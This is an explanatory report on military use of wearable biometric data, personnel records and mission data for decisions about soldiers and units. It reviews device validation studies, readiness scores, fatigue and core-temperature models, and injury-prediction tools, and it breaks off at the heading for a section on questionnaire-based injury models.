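# Biometric, Performance and Mission Data in Military Decisions about People and Units

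## What data leaders see and what they decide with it

Military leaders decide who stands guard, which crew goes to the range first and which officer gets a battalion. They have long based these decisions on what they saw, what subordinates told them and what earlier commanders had written in a file. Armed forces now add data from rings and watches that soldiers wear, from personnel and medical databases, and from systems that log what units do in training and combat. Software turns these data into a score, an alert, a ranking or a recommendation. The software counts as decision support if the leader formally still makes the decision.

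The United States is pushing the practice hard. In May 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War memo *Warfighter Performance Optimization* (2026), in which he complains that the department maintains its weapons more rigorously than the performance of its people. That memo and a second one begin a yearlong plan that ends with new programmes and pilots in 2027, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon demands human performance data from services in fitness overhaul* (2026). The Army is meanwhile testing apps and dashboards for Holistic Health and Fitness, a programme it started in 2018 and plans to extend to all soldiers. Seck's *Army leaders wary of ‘data fatigue’ as fitness management system rolls out* (2026) reports that Army leaders have not settled how much performance data they can show anyone before it becomes noise.

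### Three kinds of data

Biometric data here means measurements of the body's state, such as heart rate, sleep and temperature. *Integrating Biometrics, Policy, and Data-Driven Training* (Armendariz, Walcutt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Pentagon's directive on biometrics uses the word in an older sense, for fixed marks of identity. In a typical example of the newer sense, the Army's Sustainment Command bought 30 smart watches and 30 smart rings for volunteers in 2024. *ASC embraces wearable technology to improve overall Soldier fitness* (Baltos, 2024) describes an app that combines the wearer's sleep, recent activity, heart rate and temperature into a daily readiness score, a single number or colour that estimates fitness for a task.

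Performance and personnel records cover a service member's evaluations, test results, postings, and medical and disciplinary history. The Commander's Risk Reduction Toolkit, an Army web tool, gathers such records from 26 data sources and displays up to 40 risk factors for a soldier, including deployments, legal trouble and substance abuse, according to the U.S. Army's *Army publishes guidance on the use of the Commander’s Risk Reduction Toolkit* (2021).

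Mission data record what a person, crew or unit did and achieved in training or operations. Examples include gunnery scores, the confirmed hits that Ukraine's ePoints scheme uses to rank units, and casualty reports. *The Army Medical Enterprise*, by the Army's surgeon general (Izaguirre, 2026), describes a September 2025 exercise in which the 82nd Airborne Division sent live casualty data from medics' software into Maven Smart System, a command platform.

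Biometric, performance and mission data each have a weakness. Biometric data such as pulse describe the body and only indirectly show how well someone does the job. Performance evaluations contain an earlier commander's opinions, so a model trained on them learns those opinions too. A unit's mission results depend on the enemy, the weather and honest reporting as much as on skill. Armendariz and colleagues want to combine all three kinds of data in one system that would tell commands who is ready for which task, but that system would have the same weaknesses.

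### Decisions about units and about individuals

Decisions about a unit cover how hard it trains, when it rests or rotates out, and how many people and how much equipment it gets. The Modern War Institute's *Can biometric data make units more combat ready?* describes a small one, in which a platoon sergeant in gunnery week has to choose between one more practice run and sleep for the crews. On a larger scale, Izaguirre describes software at I Corps that estimates casualties by severity so that staffs can plan evacuation and resupply.

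Decisions about an individual determine whether someone works that day, sees a doctor, gets a place on a course, is promoted or loses a post. In the American services, selection boards generally decide promotions by weighing evaluations, assignments, military education, awards and leadership experience. Hegseth also wants a "data-driven" metric of warfighting ability, though Gordon (2026) found it unclear whether this would build on existing standards or create a separate standard.

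The two types of decision tolerate error differently. If a model is wrong about one soldier in ten, and wrong in both directions, the brigade's average may still come out about right and its commander can plan on it. The soldier whom the model got wrong gains nothing from that. (If all the errors lean the same way, the average is wrong too.)

The Army's MOS Health Dashboard is a clear example of unit-level data. For each military occupational specialty (MOS), the Army's term for a soldier's job, it compares the number of soldiers on hand with the number authorised. *Army deploys new data visualization tool to track talent and skill requirements* (Suh, 2025) reports that it also tracks promotions, departures, time on station and the medical or administrative problems that keep people from deploying. The figures come from the personnel and pay system through Vantage, the Army's main data platform.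 If soldiers in one specialty leave faster than the schools train replacements, headquarters can shift recruiting, training places or bonuses. *New Vantage Dashboard Enhances Readiness Reporting* (Kempe, 2026) describes a tool that is still being refined, with plans to add predictive analytics and automated alerts. Both articles are Army announcements and neither gives a case where the dashboard changed a decision, so they are mainly evidence of what the Army intends.

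The Risk Reduction Toolkit runs on the same platform but gives a much closer view of soldiers. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2021-10 (Commander's Risk Reduction Toolkit)* (2021), company and battalion commanders and their senior sergeants can look up individual soldiers, while brigades and higher headquarters get aggregate data, meaning group figures with individual identities removed. Wearable programmes tend to withhold individual data from lower levels of command as well. The Sustainment Command does not see any individual's readings. *Oura's Geoff Wylde on Building Wearables That Guide Troop Readiness and Effectiveness* (Petersen, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Oura, which makes smart rings. The wearer sees everything, a coach sees what the wearer agrees to share, and the command gets aggregates. Aggregation protects individuals less well in small groups. If the average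 for a crew of four drops, a commander who knows which member has a newborn at home can work out whose readings changed.

### From a pulse to an order

When a soldier wears a watch to sleep during an exercise, the night's readings may influence the order given the next morning. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from sensor to decision, and error can enter at each one.

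The watch's sensor shines green light into the skin and measures how much returns, which changes as blood pulses through the small vessels. Movement, a loose strap, sweat, a tattoo or darker skin can degrade the signal. Baltos notes that a ring may be less accurate than a watch in cold weather, because less blood reaches the fingers.

Software then finds the peak of each pulse, times the gaps between peaks and reduces them to a feature, a number that summarises the raw signal. The most important feature for readiness is heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between heartbeats, which physiologists use as an indirect sign of stress and recovery. The usual formula squares the difference between each gap and the next, averages the squares and takes the square root of that average. Gaps of 1,000, 1,040, 990 and 1,030 milliseconds differ by 40, −50 and 40, which gives an HRV of about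 44 milliseconds. If the software misses the peak between the two middle gaps, they merge into one gap of 2,030 milliseconds and the calculated HRV rises above 1,000 milliseconds.

Manufacturers filter out noisy stretches to prevent this, but the sensor's sampling rate still limits accuracy. Lepley and colleagues report that sampling the light 40 to 50 times a second can bias the figure by more than 20%, compared with less than 2% at 100 to 200 times a second. Strictly speaking, the watch measures pulse rate variability, since each pulse takes a slightly different time to reach the wrist. Lepley and colleagues consider this measure good enough for following one person's trend at rest but a poor substitute for an electrocardiogram.

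Next, a model estimates sleep from stillness and pulse, because a watch cannot record brain waves as sleep laboratories do. Wearables detect 95% or more of true sleep, but they tend to count a person who lies awake and still as sleeping, so they can overstate how much a worried soldier slept. They are less accurate at sorting sleep into stages, detecting only about 50 to 86% of each stage.

A readiness score is harder to check than a pulse reading, because readiness has no reference measurement comparable to an electrocardiogram. Lepley and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 such scores from ten manufacturers, which found that the weightings generally lacked published validation. The score is a proxy for what the leader cares about, and proxies can fail. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables* (Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), 39 civilians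 wore a WHOOP wristband for three months and answered daily questions. Their heart rate variability (HRV) averaged 63.5 milliseconds when they reported stress and 63.1 when they did not, which is no detectable difference. It was slightly lower when they felt energised. The body may register strain that people do not notice, but these data do not support reading low HRV as a sign that a soldier feels stressed.

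The dashboard then converts the score to a colour. WHOOP's recovery score is green from 67 up, yellow from 34 to 66 and red below that. The colour can therefore change when the score moves by one point, or stay the same when it moves by thirty.

The last step is the order, and a correct colour can still lead to a bad one, because infection, hard training and a night of drinking may all move the same numbers. In Ungaro and colleagues' study, alcohol lowered HRV by far more than feeling ill did. The sensible response is often to find out the cause. Army Times' *This Army program prevented disease outbreak in a unit deploying to Afghanistan* (2021) describes a unit that started wearing rings, wristbands and watches shortly before it deployed. A couple of soldiers showed raised heart rates, and their commanders sent them to medical, where they learned they had the beginnings of a strep infection.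 That order took little effort, was easy to reverse and led to a proper examination. One success doesn't show how often a heart rate rises for no reason worth treating.

### What an alert is worth

A standard calculation answers that last question. Suppose a model predicts which soldiers will get injured in the next month, and 20 out of 1,000 will be. This 2% is the base rate, or how common the outcome is before any prediction. Suppose also that the model flags 80% of the soldiers who will get injured (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

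| | Will be injured | Will not be injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged soldiers, or 14%, will get hurt. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is what a commander with a list of names most needs to know. If the base rate were 20%, two thirds of the soldiers the same model flagged would get hurt.

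Setting the alarm to go off more easily raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which covers every possible setting. It is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models in cancer medicine, explains that an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but warns against relying on AUC alone. A model also needs calibration, meaning that among soldiers with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% do get hurt. Doubling every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* reports that, in surgery, a good AUC for a rare outcome can hide serious failings and does not indicate the positive predictive value. Most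 of the outcomes that worry commanders, such as suicide or serious injury, are also rare.

A pattern that is true of a group may also be a poor guide to any one member. In Ungaro and colleagues' study, HRV averaged 59.3 milliseconds when people felt ill and 61.9 when they did not, a statistically significant difference. But the published error margins imply that single-night readings varied around those averages by roughly 15 to 18 milliseconds. If that variation was roughly bell-shaped, a random sick-day reading would be lower than a random healthy-day reading about 55 times in 100, which is an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing people with their own baseline could do better, since some of the variation comes from differences between people. However, a pattern found across people may not hold within one person. Gunners with high HRV may outshoot gunners with low HRV because they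 are fitter, and it would not follow that any one gunner shoots worse after a night of low HRV.

### Informing, screening and deciding

How much harm a wrong score does depends on where in the process the software is used. A tool that informs, such as the MOS dashboard, shows a figure to a leader who can also look at everything else. A screening tool, such as the US Army's algorithm for battalion command, takes people off the list before any human looks. Screening saves the most labour, but it also hides the most mistakes because nobody opens the files of the officers it removes. A tool that decides acts without a human. For example, roster software could remove a pilot from the next day's flight whenever a readiness score falls below 40.

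Leaders are formally free to ignore an advisory tool, but people sometimes follow such tools when they shouldn't and reject them when they shouldn't. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong, as when a sergeant sends out a visibly feverish driver because the dashboard is green. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an output that is more accurate than one's own judgement. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, so a count of overrides alone cannot show which error people are making. A leader has good reason to override when they have information that the model lacks.

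Explainability is how well a person can find out which inputs produced a model's output, and why. It helps leaders because a red readiness score caused by three hours of sleep calls for a different order than one caused by a loose sensor strap. With commercial readiness scores, leaders often cannot tell these cases apart because manufacturers disclose little about how they weight the inputs, a practice criticized in the review *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training*.

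### The case for and the case against

The case for these tools starts with the weaknesses of relying on leaders' instinct. The officers and health officials who ran a wearables pilot during a Stryker brigade's gunnery, writing for the Modern War Institute, observe that the Army tracks ammunition and maintenance precisely but judges exhaustion by who looks worn out. Such judgments can be wrong, and because they leave no record, nobody can check how often a sergeant was right or whether the sergeant went easier on some soldiers than on others. Scores have faults too, but they can be checked in this way. The evidence then has to show that the measurements add something to what a good sergeant already sees, and that units with the data make better decisions.

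The argument against these tools is that a leader may end up managing the score instead of the soldier. Commanders have a strong reason to comply with a red score, because they will have to explain themselves if they override it and lose someone, but probably won't if they complied. The tools also reduce soldiers' privacy. *New Army computer tool will give commanders detailed risk assessments* (Dickstein, 2020) reported that the Risk Reduction Toolkit gives commanders their soldiers' detailed military and personal histories on one screen. Armendariz and colleagues, who favour collecting more data, concede that aviators will not willingly wear sensors if they think the data could count against them in evaluations. Soldiers who take the ring off, or learn how to get good readings from it, make the data worse for everyone. So the evidence also has to show how often the tools are wrong about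 individuals, whether leaders overrule them when they should, and who is accountable for the decision when nobody overruled the tool.

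## Laboratory tests of sensors and physiological models

Researchers test a wearable by having people wear it alongside a trusted reference instrument and comparing the readings. They usually report the bias and the limits of agreement. The bias is the average difference, which shows whether the device reads high or low overall. The limits of agreement are the range that contains about 95% of the individual differences. A device with almost no bias can still have very wide limits, in which case it is usually good enough for estimating a company's average but not for making a decision about one soldier.

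### Heart rate and heart rate variability

Wearables measure heart rate well when the wearer is asleep. Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, compared rings and watches with a chest strap that records the heart's electrical signal. Thirteen adults, some of them civilians and contractors from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, slept at home with the devices for a total of 536 nights. On average, overnight heart rate readings from two generations of the Oura ring were off by about one beat a minute, and those from the WHOOP 4.0 band and a Polar watch were off by a little under two.

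The same devices measured HRV less accurately. The average error was 6% for the newer Oura ring, 7% for the older one, 8% for WHOOP, 11% for a Garmin watch and 16% for the Polar. These errors are large compared with the effects a commander might want to detect. At the HRV levels in Ungaro and colleagues' study, an 8% error is about 5 milliseconds, nearly twice the average drop they found when people felt ill.

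Measuring heart rate optically is harder during exertion because movement disturbs the light signal. In Lignier, Tourula and colleagues (2026), *Validation of the ECTemp™ algorithm in construction workers*, 60 workers wore a Garmin Instinct 2 watch and a chest strap through a summer shift. The watch differed from the strap by 1.6 beats a minute on average, and about 95% of its readings fell between 8 beats below the strap's and 11 above. That is accurate enough to tell hard work from rest, but not to detect a change of five beats a minute. Earlier studies generally found watches less accurate than straps. The workers weren't marching with packs, so the result applies only roughly to infantry.

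Heart rate variability (HRV) measurements are less likely to stay accurate during hard physical work, because one missed pulse can badly distort the result. Dial and colleagues tested HRV measurements only during sleep, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to a soldier on the move.

### Sleep and sleep stages

Sleep trackers are tested against polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone that a technician scores in 30-second periods. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025), 62 adults spent a night in a Belgian sleep laboratory, each wearing two to four devices on their wrists. Each device recognised more than 90% of the periods of sleep, but only 29 to 52% of the periods when people were awake. The Garmin recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after people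 first fell asleep, while polysomnography recorded 42.

| Device | Average error in total sleep (minutes) | Limits of agreement (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense | +6 | −125 to +137 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | +11 | −70 to +93 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | +20 | −38 to +78 |
| WHOOP 4.0 | +24 | −101 to +150 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | +38 | −83 to +160 |
| Withings Scanwatch | +40 | −93 to +172 |

The Fitbit Sense has the smallest bias in the table but some of the widest limits. WHOOP's upper limit means that it could plausibly record seven and a half hours of sleep for a driver who slept five. The participants averaged 46 years old and some had suspected sleep apnoea, so readings might be more accurate for young soldiers. Some data were also lost, as 18 of 43 Garmin recordings and 15 of 35 Apple recordings failed wholly or in part.

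For sleep stages, Schyvens and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance; 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The six devices scored from 0.21 to 0.53, and the Apple Watch scored highest. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* summarises a 2023 test of 75 people in which the same Apple model and the third-generation Oura ring scored between 0.2 and 0.4. If one watch model's scores can vary this much between studies, its minutes of deep sleep are an unreliable basis for predicting anything, including the gunnery scores that researchers tried to predict from them in one Army pilot study. Schyvens and colleagues think the better devices can still track large, lasting changes in a person's sleep.

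Most of this testing took place at night, but soldiers often sleep by day. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* found that all three devices distinguished sleep from waking very well, but listed night-shift workers among the groups that researchers still need to study.

### Turning sleep into expected alertness

Biomathematical fatigue models translate hours of sleep into expected performance, which is more useful to a planner than the hours alone. *Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring* (Bozzi, Celidonio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such models could complement current practice, in which pilots rate their own fatigue and commanders use their judgement. A well-known military example is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), which Steven Hursh and colleagues published in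 2004 and the US Air Force has used in scheduling software.

SAFTE treats the body's store of rest as a reservoir that holds 2,880 units when full. Each waking minute drains half a unit, so four days without sleep would empty it. Sleep refills the reservoir, and does so faster when the level is low or the body clock favours sleep, up to a ceiling of 3.4 units a minute. The model then predicts effectiveness as a percentage:

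Effectiveness = 100 × (reservoir level ÷ 2,880) + body-clock term + sleep-inertia term

The body-clock term adds a 24-hour wave to a 12-hour wave half its size. The combined wave is lowest near 4 a.m. and highest near 8 p.m. SAFTE multiplies it by 7 percentage points in a fully rested person and by up to 12 as the reservoir empties, so it predicts a larger early-morning drop for tired people. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, subtracts up to 5 points at first and fades within about two hours.

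If a gunner wakes at 6 a.m. with a full reservoir and stays awake, the reservoir is down to 85.4% by 8 p.m., but the body clock adds 10 points, so predicted effectiveness is about 95%. By 4 a.m. the reservoir has fallen to 77.1% and the body clock subtracts 10.6 points, leaving predicted effectiveness at 66.5%. Most of that eight-hour drop comes from the body clock, so a leader who looked only at hours since waking would underestimate it.

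The model is weaker for decisions about individuals because its standard constants are the same for everyone. Two people who slept the same hours get the same score, although people differ considerably in how they cope with lost sleep. Errors in the sleep data also affect the score. If a watch counts an hour of lying awake as sleep, the model leaves out 30 units of drain and adds roughly 60 units of recovery, so it overstates effectiveness by about three points.

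Other researchers try to measure fatigue directly from body signals. Jaiswal, Zaki Zadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Fatigue with Multimodal Wearable Sensors and Machine Learning*, recorded heart, skin, muscle and brain signals from 32 people who played memory games and ran on a treadmill. Their best models detected mental fatigue with 84% accuracy and physical fatigue with about 80%. But the researchers labelled all readings taken after the harder memory games as mentally fatigued, so a model could score well by detecting anything else that changed over the session. They took the physical fatigue readings 90 seconds after a two-minute uphill run, which is very different from the third day of a field exercise. Bozzi and colleagues, who are developing sensor clothing for European soldiers, report 90% accuracy at detecting stress, but they used public recordings of people doing laboratory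 tasks such as mental arithmetic.

### Estimating core temperature from heart rate

Exertional heat stroke can kill, but the reliable ways to measure core temperature, a rectal probe or a sensor pill, are impractical for a whole company on a march. Mark Buller and colleagues, working largely at a US Army research institute, therefore developed an algorithm, now called ECTemp, that estimates core temperature from heart rate alone. *Validity of a noninvasive estimation of deep body temperature* (Hunt, Buller and colleagues, 2019) gives its equations in full.

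The algorithm is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy readings. Each minute it predicts the temperature, works out what heart rate it would expect at that temperature, and corrects the prediction by a small fraction of the gap between the expected and measured heart rates. Let T be the estimated temperature in degrees Celsius and v the variance of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty:

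1. Predicted temperature: T′ = T from the previous minute
2. Predicted variance: v′ = v from the previous minute + 0.000484
3. Slope: c = 384.4286 − 9.1428 × T′
4. Gain: k = v′c ÷ (c²v′ + 356.4544)
5. New temperature: T = T′ + k × (measured heart rate − expected heart rate), where expected heart rate = −4.5714 × T′² + 384.4286 × T′ − 7887.1
6. New variance: v = (1 − kc) × v′

The first step carries the previous temperature estimate forward unchanged, and the second adds some uncertainty because the temperature may have drifted by a few hundredths of a degree. The slope is the rise in heart rate, in beats a minute, that goes with a one-degree rise in temperature. The constant 356.4544 is the square of about 19 beats a minute, the assumed spread of heart rates among people at the same temperature. The gain determines how much the new heart rate changes the estimate, and it has to be small because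 that spread is so wide.

Suppose a soldier starts at 37.0 °C with a variance of 0.01, and the strap measures 150 beats a minute. The filter's predicted heart rate at that temperature is 78.5, so the gap is 71.5. Multiplying the gap by the gain, 0.00128, raises the estimate by 0.09 degrees to 37.09 °C. Once the filter settles, each beat above the predicted rate adds roughly a thousandth of a degree a minute. A short sprint therefore barely changes the estimate, while an hour of hard marching raises it noticeably. An hour of fear can also raise it, because the filter cannot distinguish between causes of a fast heart rate. Hunt and colleagues list psychological stress, time of day and static effort among the influences that researchers still need to test.

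Buller and colleagues first tested the algorithm across a range of military groups and activities. They found a root mean square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) of 0.30 °C, a bias of −0.03 °C and limits of agreement of ±0.63 °C. Hunt and colleagues tested it on eight men who walked on a treadmill in 33-kilogram bomb-disposal suits and rested between bouts. The results were nearly the same, with an error of 0.32 °C, almost no bias and limits of ±0.64 °C. The algorithm therefore works under a heavy load, at least in a laboratory and at moderate temperatures.

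The estimate was less accurate at high temperatures, where accuracy matters most. When the walker's true temperature was above 38.5 °C, the estimate was 0.32 °C too low on average, and at four of the hottest peaks it was 0.5 to 0.8 °C too low. The study also has little data from that range because most bouts ended when the walker's heart rate, rather than temperature, reached the safety limit.

An independent check was less favourable. In *Data-driven estimation of core body temperature during physical activity under heat exposure*, Zhao, Li and Bergmann (2026) re-estimated the filter's constants on two sets of laboratory data and tested it on held-out trials. The error was 0.41 °C for treadmill walking and 0.66 °C for cycling. The filter detected 71% of readings at or above 38.0 °C in the walkers but only 33% in the cyclists. It tracked the cyclists' temperatures less well than a constant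 guess at the average would have. The cyclists had worked hard in light clothing in one stage and gently in firefighting gear in the other, which probably weakened the link between heart rate and core temperature on which the filter depends. A version that also used skin temperature from the chest detected 77% of these readings in the walkers and 81% in the cyclists, but gave more false alarms.

Lignier and colleagues tested a later version of the algorithm on 102 building-site workers who swallowed sensor pills. With chest-strap data, the estimates were 0.16 °C too low on average, with limits of agreement from −0.75 to +0.43 °C. In three workers, the estimate tended to fall as the temperature measured by the pill rose. Replacing the strap with the watch changed the estimates by 0.03 °C on average, so most of the error comes from inferring temperature from heart rate, and a better watch would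 not remove it. Lignier and colleagues conclude that the method is adequate "at a group level".

### One soldier at the heat limit

A tool that is accurate for a group can still be wrong about a particular soldier. Hunt and colleagues suggest stopping work when the estimate reaches 38.4 °C. They calculate that this would keep 97.5% of people from exceeding a true temperature of 39.0 °C. Suppose a company of 100 soldiers is marching in conditions like those of their study, with a true average of 38.0 °C. Individual estimates around that temperature scatter by about 0.33 °C, but if the errors are independent, they nearly cancel out over 100 people. The dashboard would show a company average of about 37.95 °C, which is close enough for the commander to judge the pace.

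For a soldier in that company whose true temperature is 39.0 °C, the filter's average estimate is 38.68 °C, because it reads low in this range, and 95% of estimates fall between 38.12 and 39.24 °C. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, about one estimate in six falls below the 38.4 °C cut-off and the soldier keeps marching. The stated 97.5% is too high because it was calculated from the error across all temperatures, which ignores the filter's low readings at high temperatures. In the study's own data, the cut-off caught only 19 of the 22 readings above 39.0 °C, or 86%.

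The commander could lower the cut-off to about 38.1 °C to catch nearly everyone at 39.0 °C, but this would also stop about a third of soldiers at a harmless 38.0 °C. A sergeant who keeps pulling healthy people off a march will soon ignore the alarm. An estimate of this quality is reason enough to check a soldier more closely, but not to overlook one who is stumbling.

### Forecasting heart rate on a ruck march

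A warning would be more useful if it came before the strain. In *Generalize Then Personalize*, Raju, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast heart rate during ruck marches, which are marches with a loaded pack. Military data of this kind are scarce. The study used data from 13 marches by eight male Army medics, who each carried a 15.9-kilogram pack for 6.4 kilometres at about 6.4 kilometres an hour. A chest strap recorded heart rate, and a second device recorded speed, acceleration and accumulated physical work.

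Raju and colleagues trained three types of neural network to forecast either the next 30 seconds of heart rate from the last 90 seconds of data, or the next minute from the last two minutes. They trained each network in three ways: only on data from the medic it would be tested on, only on data from the other medics, or on the other medics' data first and then on that medic's. They repeated this for all eight medics, always testing on the last fifth of the medic's data. For comparison, they also used a simple forecast that repeats the last heart rate.

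| Forecast for the next minute | Average error (beats a minute) | Error at the 60th second |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Train on the person only | 8.0–8.9 | 8.9–9.9 |
| Train on the group only | 5.9–6.2 | 8.1–8.2 |
| Train on the group, then the person | 5.6–5.7 | 7.6–7.7 |

Across the three types of network and both the 30-second and 60-second forecasts, training on the group first cut the average error by 2.2 to 4.3 beats compared with training on the person alone. One or two marches are evidently too little data to train a network from scratch on one person. Personalising a group-trained network gave a much smaller gain, at most half a beat, which Raju and colleagues could not distinguish from chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. The gain was somewhat larger at the end of the forecast, up to 0.7 beats, but was statistically clear for only one of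 the three networks.

Averaged over the minute, the best network outperformed the crudest forecast by less than a tenth of a beat, because heart rate seldom changes much in so short a time. The networks' advantage at the 60th second was about one beat, which was also not significant in the corrected test. With eight participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, its results give a commander no reason yet to prefer the forecast to the current reading, and a minute leaves little time to act on either. The study did not test whether the forecasts anticipate injury or heat illness.

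### Why readiness scores are hard to check

Anyone can check SAFTE or the temperature filter with a spreadsheet because their developers published the equations. Commercial readiness scores are harder to check, starting with their inputs. Dial and colleagues left Garmin's resting heart rate out of their comparison with the chest strap because Garmin reports the lowest 30-minute average of the day without saying when it occurred. Polar calculates overnight heart rate and HRV from the first four hours of sleep. WHOOP gives extra weight to the last period of deep sleep, using an undisclosed formula. A soldier wearing all three devices could get three different HRV figures even if every sensor worked perfectly.

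WHOOP's Grosicki and Presby (2025) objected to the test in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence*. They argued that comparing WHOOP's weighted figure with a whole-night average was unfair because heart rate and HRV differ between sleep stages. They pointed to an earlier study in which WHOOP had supplied detailed data and agreement with an electrocardiogram was excellent, but acknowledged that proprietary algorithms are a persistent obstacle to validation. Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025) replied in *Contextual equivalence for accurate comparison of wearables requires transparency* that they deliberately test the number customers see. Accurate raw heartbeats do not prove that number right, because the company processes them in many steps before the app displays it. WHOOP's objection is fair as a comment on its sensor, but the reply is the stronger argument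 for a commander, whose dashboard shows the app's number.

A readiness score then combines several such figures using further undisclosed weights. Outsiders can try to infer how the score is calculated from its output. *Recovery and Readiness Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* modelled one score from its inputs with a typical error of about 3.5 points, and found that sleep contributed most, followed by physical activity and resting heart rate. This helps explain why a score changed, but does not establish that a person with a higher score marches or shoots better. If sleep dominates the score, errors in measuring sleep will also have a large effect on it.

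The product can also change after the test. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* describes how devices send data through a phone to the manufacturer's servers, where proprietary algorithms calculate the results. A company can therefore revise a formula without changing the watch, and firmware updates can alter what the sensor records. Manufacturers also replace hardware often, and *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* notes that models from the same brand can differ. Garmin had replaced the Instinct 2 by the time Lignier and colleagues published their results.

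Suppose a battalion's average readiness score falls by five points between March and September, and the manufacturer changed the formula in June. To find out whether its soldiers had changed, the battalion would need to run the March data through the September version. Consumer devices often don't keep the raw data needed to do this, according to *Navigating the Choice Between Wrist-Worn Research- and Consumer-Grade Wearables*. A soldier who wants to dispute a red score from last spring has the same problem.

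## Studies that predict what will happen to an individual

While a readiness score describes someone's state today, other tools forecast what will happen to a named person weeks or months later, such as whether a recruit will get injured, fall ill, attempt suicide or drop out of a course. Researchers can check these forecasts more directly than readiness scores, because they can look up in the records whether the event happened.

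Such a check proves more when the model is tested on people whose data were not used to build it. A model built and tested on the same 500 soldiers will nearly always look good, because a flexible model also fits chance patterns in that group, which is called overfitting. A fairer test holds some of the soldiers back. Cross-validation does this repeatedly, each time setting aside a different slice of the data and predicting it from the rest. External validation is stricter and applies the finished model to another unit, a later year or a different device. Commanders would also be applying the model to new soldiers, but few of the models below have been tested this way.

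### Force plates and movement screens

In 2020 the Army was preparing to use force plates from Sparta Science. Route Fifty's *Army looks to machine learning to predict, prevent injuries* (2020) compares them to large bathroom scales fitted with sensors. Soldiers spend about five minutes jumping, balancing and holding a plank. Software then estimates their risk of musculoskeletal injury (damage to muscles, bones and joints) and suggests exercises. The Marine Corps signed a five-year contract the same year at about $64,000 per system, according to a news story on Sparta Science's website (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *24th SOW Using Machine Learning to Prevent Injuries in Special Tactics Airmen* reported that Wagner, of Sparta Science, could not give accuracy figures for the military scans.

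Later independent figures were poor. In *Predictive utility of commercial grade technologies for assessing musculoskeletal injury risk* (2023), Bird, Koltun and colleagues tested 689 Marine officer candidates at the start of a ten-week course. The candidates jumped on Sparta's plates and did squats, lunges and hops in front of DARI, a camera system that also produces scores. During the course, 160 of them (23%) went to physical therapy with a leg or torso injury. Sparta's health score averaged 55.5 among the injured and 56.7 among the rest. The difference was statistically significant, but the score's AUC was only 0.57. The DARI scores did no better.

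Sparta's software also sorted the candidates into five risk groups. In the lowest-risk group, 25% were injured, compared with 6 of 48 (12.5%) in the highest-risk group. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance. Still, a commander who had eased training for the "high-risk" candidates would have eased it for the group that needed it least.

Bird and colleagues then built 15 models of their own, using the measurements behind the scores along with age, sex and three-mile run time. They added artificial injured cases to balance the training data. On those data, the random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, reached AUCs of up to 0.97. On the 30% of candidates held back, the 15 models had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.62. Models that used only age, sex and run time had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.61, so the measurements from the expensive equipment added almost nothing.

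An earlier study at the same school, *Unsupervised Clustering Techniques Identify Movement Strategies in the Countermovement Jump*, had more promising results. Candidates with one jumping pattern were injured 2.2 times as often as those with another, though each group included both injured and uninjured candidates. The Sparta health score also predicted little better than chance in Air Force special warfare trainees, for whom Bird and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. *Force plate vertical jump scans are not a valid proxy* (Scott, Hando and colleagues, 2022) found that such trainees' scans correlated only weakly even with their standing broad jump. Eckart and Sharma-Ghimire found that college athletes' proprietary risk scores did not consistently match the underlying mechanics of their jumps.

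The Functional Movement Screen needs no sensors. A tester grades seven movements, such as a deep squat and a lunge, and adds up the grades. Early studies linked a total of 14 or lower to injury, but *Predictive Utility of the Functional Movement Screen and Y-Balance Test* reports that critics faulted their design. *Risk factors for injuries in female soldiers* summarises a test in an Israeli fitness instructors' course, where the total was little better than chance at predicting which women would get injured. A cut-off of 14 flagged 42% of the women who got injured and 37% of those who did not. With a cut-off of 12, the shares were 24% and 17%.

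Pain during the movements seems more useful than the grade for predicting injury. *Musculoskeletal Injury Risk Stratification* lists this pain among the risk factors with strong evidence, along with earlier injury, low fitness, high body mass index and female sex.

### Injury models built on questionnaires and records

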